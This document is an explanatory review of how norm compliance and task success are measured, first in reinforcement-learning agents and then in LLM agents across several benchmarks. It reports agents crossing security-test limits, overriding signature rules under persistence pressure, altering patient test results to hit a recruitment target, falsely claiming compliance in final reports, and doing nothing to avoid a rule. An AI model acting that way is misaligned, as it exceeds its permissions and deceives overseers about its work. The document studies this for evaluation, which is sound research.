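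The average doesn't show how the violations are distributed either. If the robot enters the walkway 10 times in one run and never in the next 199, the average is still 10/200 = 0.05. With discounting, later violations also count for less. If γ is 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a violation, so the robot can reduce its discounted total by postponing violations.

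This design is useful when people care about an average or a total. For example, a factory may have to keep its average emissions below some level, and one bad day does little harm if the other days are better. A constrained process can also represent a town's willingness to accept one courier trip in ten through the school street. No fixed penalty could produce that rate. A penalty of 0.30 would make the two routes equally attractive to the robot, and the limit then determines how often it takes each.

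To forbid violations, the designer can set d to 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be 0 only if the probability of a violation is 0. But the robot would then stay where it is if the long route carried even a 1% chance of drifting into the walkway, as with the courier's side constraint.

The guarantee also applies only to a policy that solves the problem. An RL agent has to try actions to learn what they do, so it may break the norm many times during training. The direct limits that Ramirez and colleagues recommended in 2025 fall under this approach, but the designer still has to decide whether a limit must hold on average or in every run.

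### Checking each action

Neufeld's Normative Supervisor is a program that checks an RL agent's options at every step. It works as follows:

1. It translates the agent's current state and norms into a defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid in that state.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses whichever remaining action its learned policy prefers.
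4. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor offers the "lesser evil", meaning the actions that violate the fewest norms.

The agent therefore has no allowance of violations to use up over many runs. If the supervisor has correct information, it lets the agent break a norm only when every available action would break one. The supervisor doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goal, because it may remove the action the agent needs.

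Neufeld tested the supervisor mainly on versions of the computer game Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for extra points. Neufeld's "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Neufeld ran the full game with two learned policies, "safe" and "hungry". Under the norm, the hungry policy lost points it would otherwise have earned by eating ghosts.

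| Maze and norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no supervisor | 68.5% | 441.71 | Not restricted |
| Small maze, vegan | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Full maze, vegan, safe policy | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.020 |
| Full maze, vegan, hungry policy | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.043 |
| Full maze, vegan, no power pellets, hungry policy | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| Full maze, vegan, whole regions forbidden, hungry policy | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

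In the small maze, Pac-Man complied perfectly but won far fewer games, probably because he had few safe places to go when the supervisor removed an action. In the full maze, the safe policy won slightly more games with the supervisor than without it. This suggests that how much compliance reduces wins depends heavily on what else the agent can do.

The hungry policy ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games despite the supervisor. Neufeld examined the supervisor's violation reports and found that Pac-Man had no compliant action in any of these cases. He was either trapped between two scared ghosts or stuck in a dead end with one beside him. Neufeld proves that these are the only two situations in the game that force him to break the vegan norm.

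Pac-Man could still have avoided many of these traps by acting differently a few steps earlier, but his supervisor looked only one step ahead, as did the supervisor of the care robot that met two conflicting demands. One remedy is to forbid the situations that lead to a trap. When Neufeld told Pac-Man not to eat power pellets, the ghosts were never scared, so he could never eat them. But under this rule his share of games won fell to 13.9%.

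Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, so the norms don't explain all of this fall. His policy had learned to play without the norms. It kept recommending a direction that the supervisor had blocked, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still, so he could stay there until a ghost caught him. When Neufeld forbade whole regions around the power pellets, Pac-Man kept the norms but lost every game, because those regions also contained food he had to eat to win.

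The "lesser evil" step can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In one trap, standing still would break only the vegan norm, but moving in either direction would break the new rule as well, so the supervisor recommended standing still. A separate test added a second ban on eating the blue ghost, so that eating it broke more norms than eating the orange one. With the hungry policy, the number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.023 to 0.002, while orange ones rose from 0.020 to 0.034.

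This method is simple, but its result depends on how the designer writes the norms. If the designer states the same ban twice, breaking it counts twice, even if nobody meant it to be more serious.

The supervisor can also miss a violation if its description of the game is wrong. In a test where only blue ghosts were forbidden, Pac-Man ate one in 100 games without triggering a report. He and the ghost had moved into a power pellet's square at the same time. The game made the ghost scared after he moved but before determining who ate whom, so the supervisor had treated the ghost as an ordinary one.

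Neufeld then forbade Pac-Man from entering such squares when a ghost was near. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games, but won 87 instead of 94. With more training and 1,000 games for each version, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won about 90% of games, with or without the extra rule. So the drop in wins in the smaller test may have been due to chance or to the agent's limited training.

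Neufeld also tested a merchant who collects wood and ore while travelling through a forest. One set of norms forbids him from entering dangerous areas, and requires him to give up his goods if someone attacks him there. He can't avoid the first dangerous area, so he enters it and gives up his goods when attacked. Later, when he has a choice, he takes the safe route. Neufeld had failed to produce this behaviour with constraints written in LTL, even when they allowed for weaker forms of compliance.

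The supervisor decides quickly in these small games. In the vegan tests, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and finding the lesser evil, when needed, took 45.6 milliseconds. But each game has only a few precisely defined objects and actions, and someone had already translated the norms into those terms. A robot in a real building would first have to recognise what it was looking at.

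Neufeld's other method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, puts the norms into training. The agent learns from two objectives, one for its original task and one that penalizes breaking a norm. It can then learn routes that avoid trouble, which the supervisor alone can't teach it. Neufeld concludes that both methods are effective but flawed, and that they work best together.

A supervisor that checks only whether the next action breaks a norm would miss norm avoidance, such as when the tram in Alcaraz's 2026 experiments waited until it was late so that it could speed. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to take into account why the tram was late, or the designer would have to add a norm against waiting for that purpose.

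### Repairing a plan and building a process

A supervisor has to correct the agent in every run, but an organisation that has written down its process can correct the process once. In their 2011 chapter, Governatori and colleagues identified two tasks that arise from testing a description of an organisation and its norms for compliance. Someone has to revise the description if it fails, or turn it into a process that people can follow if it passes.

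In 2013 members of the group began to develop a method for the first task. It starts from a logical theory of the agent's environment, norms, abilities and attitudes, and uses the tests for norm and outcome compliance to check whether the agent fails either. It then looks for a revision that restores compliance with both standards at once, because a change that fixes one can easily damage the other.

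Suppose a bakery sells a nut cake, and a new law requires a label on any cake that contains nuts. The bakery has several ways to revise its process:

| Revision | Keeps the law | Reaches the goal of selling nut cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Label each cake before selling it. | Yes | Yes |
| Stop selling nut cakes. | Yes | No |
| Leave out the nuts. | Yes | No, unless the owner would accept selling another cake |
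| Delete the law from the theory. | Only in the theory | Yes |

A search that checked only the law could select the second row. If the search could change any part of the theory, it might select the last row, where the theory passes both tests but the bakery still breaks the law. Someone therefore has to specify which parts the method may change. The bakery can change its recipes and goals, but not the law or the facts about its ovens.

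Some problems have no acceptable revision, so it helps to check whether one exists before looking for it. The researchers do this with the labels their logic attaches to each statement, which record whether the rules prove it. These labels show which conclusions a revision could affect. They also studied how much computation particular kinds of revision require. At the time, organisations still did most of this work by hand, which was slow and expensive.

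The companion method, by Olivieri and colleagues, starts from the compliant situation that revision produces and builds a graph of all the lawful courses of action open to the agent. *Compliance by Design* describes an algorithm that first works backwards from the compliant outcomes to the facts, following the steps by which the logic derived each outcome. The algorithm then converts the result into a process diagram by finding the points where paths split or join.

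For the bakery, the outcome is a labelled nut cake that a customer has bought. Working backwards, the sale requires a baked cake and a label. Staff can print the label or write it by hand, but either way they need the list of ingredients. The diagram therefore starts with that list and splits into two branches, one for baking the cake and one for either printing or handwriting the label. The branches join before the sale, when staff attach the label.

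Staff can bake first or make the label first, and they can make the label in two ways, so the diagram allows four runs. All four end with the sale of a labelled cake, because the sale can't begin until both branches are complete. Staff can choose any of the four without checking the law each time.

Within the model, this design guarantees that every completed run meets both standards, which neither regimentation nor the supervisor does. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that matters. If the printer jams, staff can still write the label by hand. But if a customer is allergic to an ingredient that the supplier left off the list, the diagram has no step for warning her, and the bakery has to decide for itself what to do.

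## Measuring rule compliance and task success in language-model agents

The bakery's staff can follow their diagram because someone worked out every lawful run in advance. In a language-model agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses each action, such as sending an email or changing a record, and then receives the result. The agent's designers can't list all its possible runs, and they can't read its priorities from a set of rules as they could with a BOID agent. To find out how often it keeps its rules and reaches its goals, researchers have to give it tasks and examine what it does.

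Researchers usually measure rule compliance and task success with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. If a task allows an agent to keep the rule and reach the goal in the same run, researchers can measure how often it does both. Otherwise, they can only measure which of the two it gives up.

### Tasks that allow joint success

*NormAct* contains 550 everyday scenes in a simulator. The model is given a picture of the scene from the agent's point of view and an ordinary goal, such as going to a rubbish bin across the road. It replies with a sequence of actions from a fixed list. The instruction doesn't mention the norm, but the picture contains evidence of it, which in this example is a marked crossing. The scenes cover eleven types of task, with 50 scenes each, including collecting a parcel where other people are queueing and asking a stranger for directions.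 The researchers confirmed that every scene has a sequence of actions that both reaches the goal and keeps the norm.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of guidance. With no guidance, the model received only the goal. With general guidance, it also received a broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules. With specific guidance, it received the rule itself, such as to use the crossing. This gave 1,650 runs at each level:

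| Guidance | Kept the norm | Joint success | Kept the norm but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| General | 43.9% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| Specific | 63.8% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

With no guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of runs. As in the earlier example with 100 scenarios, this figure and the 24.7% give only a range for joint success. If g is the rate of reaching the goal, n the rate of keeping the norm and j the rate of joint success, the range is:

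max(0, g + n − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(g, n)

Here g + n is 0.921, which is below 1, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.247. The true rate was near the top of this range, but the researchers could learn this only by checking both results in each run.

Without guidance, the most common result was that the model reached the goal but broke the norm, which happened in 779 runs. The models kept the norm in about 30% of the runs that reached the goal and only about 13% of the runs that missed it. They therefore don't seem to have had to break the norm to succeed, unlike the courier who used the school street. The scoring may explain part of this pattern, because some norms require an action that also serves the goal. In five of the eleven types of task, every run that kept the norm also reached the goal, whatever the level of guidance.

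Guidance more than doubled joint success with the same scenes and goals. It also tripled the share of runs that kept the norm but missed the goal. The clearest case is the task of asking for directions without interrupting a conversation, where specific guidance raised norm compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered joint success from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the runs with specific guidance, the model interrupted nobody but did not ask anyone for directions. This is vacuous compliance, and a benchmark that scored only the norm would have shown an improvement.

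Measuring joint success also requires an accurate test for the goal. In another task, the agent's goal is to take a toy, but a person is in the way. The agent keeps the norm if it speaks to the person before approaching the toy, or if it never approaches the toy. The norm and joint rates for this task are identical, so no model passed only the norm test by staying away. But the goal test accepts a run in which the agent only speaks to the person, so an agent can pass both tests without getting the toy.

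The researchers acknowledge that the scenes are short and artificial, and that politeness norms vary between cultures. Each model also attempted each scene only once per level of guidance, so results for single tasks are less certain than the totals.

### Prohibitions and unfinished work

An agent can keep most prohibitions by doing nothing, so it is especially important to check whether it also did its job. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change the firm's records. Of these tasks, 165 include at least one prohibition. There may be an action the agent must not take, information it must not use, or a record it must leave unchanged. Each system attempted each of these tasks once, which gives 16 × 165 = 2,640 trials:

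| Result | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every prohibition and completed the task | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Kept every prohibition but failed the task | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

An auditor who checked only the prohibitions would pass 2,408 trials, or 91.2%. More than a quarter of these trials failed the task.

The systems also rank differently on the two measures. Nemotron Super 3 120B kept the prohibitions in 157 of its 165 trials, more than any other system, but completed only 98 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them in 153 trials and completed 125 tasks, the most of any system. A firm that chose Nemotron over Claude for its compliance would have violations in four fewer trials but complete 27 fewer tasks. The difference of four could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 27 probably isn't.

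The 644 trials counted as task failures may have failed in different ways. Banerjee and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent meets every requirement they set for it, which can include doing the steps in a particular order. An agent that gave the customer what she wanted but skipped a required check would therefore fail, although we might describe this as breaking a norm and reaching the goal. The published totals also don't show how many of the 232 trials with a violation met all the other requirements, so the share of trials that met them could be anywhere from 66.8%, if none of the 232 did, to 75.6%, if all did.

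Banerjee and colleagues point out that when a prohibition goes unbroken, the model may have rejected the forbidden action, failed to act, or never had the necessary tool. At the start of each conversation turn, a classifier based on the model being tested selects a small set of tools. Every forbidden action matches a tool that exists somewhere in that business area, but the agent may not have had that tool when using it would have been tempting. Part of the 91.2% could therefore be due to missing tools rather than restraint.

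The systems succeeded 82.1% of the time on the 390 tasks without prohibitions and 66.8% of the time on the tasks with them. The two groups contain different tasks, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of prohibitions. Measuring that effect would require running the same tasks with and without their prohibitions.

A small gap between goal success and joint success can also mislead. In *AutoOntologyBench*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can organise specialist knowledge well enough to solve problems with it. They report how often agents succeeded and how often they succeeded without a policy violation, and the two rates never differ by more than 0.4 points. But their scoring can detect a violation in only two of the 16 sets of tasks, so we can infer almost nothing from the small gap about how the agents would behave if they had more opportunities to break a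 rule.

### Tasks where success proves a violation

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that an agent cannot both keep its rules and reach its goal. Its 30 tasks imitate security tests, in which a client asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a computer system but limits what it may touch. The agent has to find a secret code, which it can get only by going outside those limits. For example, it may check whether an ordinary account can read a restricted support ticket, but it must not change who owns the ticket.

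The agent can't get the code without going outside the limits, so it breaks the rule in every run where it hands in the code. The share of runs in which it hands in the code is therefore a lower bound on the share in which it breaks the rule.

Failure to hand in the code is much harder to interpret. The agent may have stopped at the limit, lacked the skill to find the code, or crossed the limit and still found nothing. Caldwell and colleagues therefore used an LLM as a judge to read each of these runs and look for actions outside the limits. Across eight models and 1,440 runs with limits, they found:

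| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Handed in the code | 227 |
| Found the code but did not hand it in | 46 |
| Went outside the limits without finding the code | 285 |
| Stayed within the limits, according to the judge | 882 |

If the researchers had counted only the codes, they would have found 227 violations and missed another 331. In the 46 runs in the second row, the agent broke the rule to get the code and then withheld it. In some of the runs the researchers read, the agent realised that it had broken the rule and spent its remaining turns looking for a permitted way to get the same code.

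Each model also attempted the tasks with no limits, which shows how often it was able to find the code. Four of the eight models illustrate how little this ability reveals about compliance:

| Model | Found the code when there were no limits | Handed in the code despite the limits | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
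| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the limits twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it was better at finding the code, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. Lack of skill may explain much of Trinity's result, the best of all eight models, because an agent that can't find its way to the boundary is less likely to cross it.

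The last column depends on the judge, which tends to flag too many violations. A security expert reviewed 100 runs in which the agent had not handed in the code, without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The expert agreed with the judge on 36 of the 50 runs it had flagged and found no violations in the 50 it had cleared. The researchers' correction for the judge's errors raises Claude Opus 4.8 from 70.0% to 77.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 34.4% to 38.1%. The gap between the two models remains large, though the correction relies on one expert's opinion.

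Caldwell and colleagues describe their violation rates as an upper bound on the rates for agents that also have a lawful way to reach the goal. This is plausible for a rule in the agent's instructions. But a lawful route doesn't help if the agent fails to take it, and in *NormAct* one was always available.

### Tasks where the agent should stop and report

Many workplaces keep their rules in internal documents rather than in the instructions for each job. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each one, the agent can finish the job only by changing something that a rule protects, such as a payment that still lacks one of its two required signatures. Nobody is available to approve the change. To comply, the agent must do what the rules allow, stop, and report that the job is incomplete.

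A program checks afterwards whether the agent changed the protected item, so the violation rates don't depend on a judge. The researchers varied two things. They put the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the instruction told the agent to consult. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", which means that the agent had instructions to keep going until the job was complete and received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped. Averaged over 12 models, the violation rates were:

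| Where the rule was | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In half of the runs that broke a rule only with persistence, the agent broke it before receiving any reminder, so the initial instruction to finish was enough to cause the violation in those runs. The reminders also included a statement that they did not come from the user. An LLM judge examined a sample of runs and found that the agent mistook a reminder for the user's permission in only 4 of 91 cases.

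Violation rates differed sharply between models. For rules in documents, six models had rates between 50% and 66% without persistence, while the other six had rates between 0.5% and 6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so the average of 43.6% is a poor guide to any particular model.

In one case described by Lee and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. When the signature rule was in a document, the model stopped twice. After the second reminder, it paid under an exception meant for a different kind of payment, even though it had just noted what the exception covered. When the user stated the same rule, the model refused to pay through all six reminders.

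The agents' own reports of what they had done were unreliable. The judge read 178 final reports from runs in which the agent had broken a rule only with persistence. In 60 of them the agent falsely claimed to have complied, and in 67 it admitted the violation, sometimes with a justification. In most of the others, it described the action without saying that it had broken a rule. This is a practical problem for Slavkovik and colleagues' proposed scheme, which relies partly on the agent's own account.

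### Rules against performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that put pressure on an agent by giving it a performance target. In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. The agent can invite the 30 and miss the target. MiniMax-M2.7 instead altered the test results of the other 25 to make those patients appear eligible.

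Each scenario has two versions that differ only in the wording of the task. The "mandated" version tells the agent that it must ensure the result. The "incentivised" version only states what a good result would bring, for example that passing a validation check means a good chance of acceptance. Twelve models attempted both versions, and their overall violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%. These five cover the full range:

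| Model | Incentivised | Mandated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

A direct order produced more violations than an incentive alone in eight of the 12 models, but three models, including GPT-5.5, broke more rules with only the incentive. Their differences are small. Each model attempted each version about 40 times, so a single run changes the rate by about 2.5 points, and the difference for GPT-5.5 is three runs. The violation rates under incentive alone are more informative than these differences, because they show that many models will break a rule to reach a target that nobody has ordered them to reach.

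With only 40 scenarios, all these rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends up to 8.8%. For a model that breaks the rules in a quarter of its runs of one version, the interval extends roughly 13 percentage points in each direction. Nearly half of the scenarios concern healthcare, drugs or clinical trials, so a model that is unusually careful with patients would look better here than it might in a bank.

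Four LLMs scored the runs from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a median score of 3 or more as an intentional violation. They excluded any score a model gave its own runs. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was a violation. This makes it unlikely that one unusual judge distorted the results, but all four could still make the same mistake. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark is suitable for comparing models but not for estimating how often agents misbehave in real use.

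### Separating ignorance, inability and choice

An agent may break a rule because it doesn't know the rule or because it puts its goal first, and it may keep a rule because it can't break it. We can distinguish these explanations only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

*NormAct* changes what the agent knows. When the researchers stated the rule, norm compliance rose by 39 points, so many of the earlier violations seem to have come from ignorance. Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro suggest what kind of ignorance this was:

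| What the model received | Kept the norm | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The general norms hardly helped, while the description helped almost as much as the rule. Gemini had apparently learned that people should use crossings but didn't connect this with the crossing in the picture. The researchers did not check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene, and some of the descriptions nearly gave the answer. In the private-room task, the description included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

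These tests can't exclude another explanation. A model that receives a rule learns both what the rule is and that the user cares about it. It might have noticed the crossing all along but treated it as unimportant until someone mentioned it. The figures would be the same whether the model was unaware of the crossing or indifferent to it.

Lee and colleagues can better judge whether agents broke rules out of ignorance, because they know what the agent read. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. The judge examined 98 of these runs, and in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common reason agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal. Most of these violations therefore look like choices, in the sense that the agent had seen the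 rule and did something else.

It is less clear why agents kept the same rule more often when the user stated it. Lee and colleagues think the models give more weight to anything presented as an instruction. That fits the results, but the user's instruction also identified the items that the rule covered, whereas an agent that read the document had to work this out from its tools. Some of those agents may have known the rule but failed to see that it applied.

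To tell whether an agent complied only because it was incapable, researchers need to know what it would do without the rule. Caldwell and colleagues test this by removing the limits. Lee and colleagues use a version of each task in which the same action is permitted. In that version, gpt-oss-20b took the action less often than any other model and often used no work tools, so in some of the runs where it broke no rule, it was probably failing to do the job. Banerjee and colleagues have no such comparison, so their 644 trials could include incapable agents as well as careful ones.

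Li and colleagues don't remove the rule either, but their scores show signs of the same problem. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate, at 16.2%, but its average severity score was 1.68, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Its violations were too few to produce that average on their own, so many of its other runs must have scored 1 or 2, which the judges used for lesser faults such as negligence. Llama seems to have deliberately broken rules less often than most models without being especially careful.

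The same researchers looked for evidence of choice by asking models to assess their own runs afterwards, and report that the models often judged their actions unethical. This shows that the models had some concept of the wrong they were doing, but not that they recognised it at the time, since a question about ethics draws attention to ethics. The written reasoning in *Unfinished-Bench* is better evidence because the models produced it before the violation, although it may not be what caused them to act.

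### Which models the results cover

These results apply only to particular models, most of which are already out of date. *NormAct* covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. The ODCV-Bench results come from a revised version of the 2025 paper, which includes models such as GPT-5.5, and the newest Claude model in *ScopeBench* is Opus 4.8. Lee and colleagues tested only open models, which anyone can download and run. Banerjee and colleagues include somewhat newer systems, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These five benchmarks have no published results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which Shao and colleagues were already using in 2026.

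Newer models don't always comply more than older ones. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors from the same developers and found that the violation rate had fallen in five families and risen in four.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In ODCV-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 broke none of the rules stated in its instructions. In *NormAct*, where models have to notice an unstated norm for themselves, the three models together kept the norm in 24.7% of runs without guidance, and Gemini 3 Pro kept it in 21.6%. Even if GPT-5.4 never kept it, Claude Opus 4.7 must have broken it in at least about 47% of its runs.
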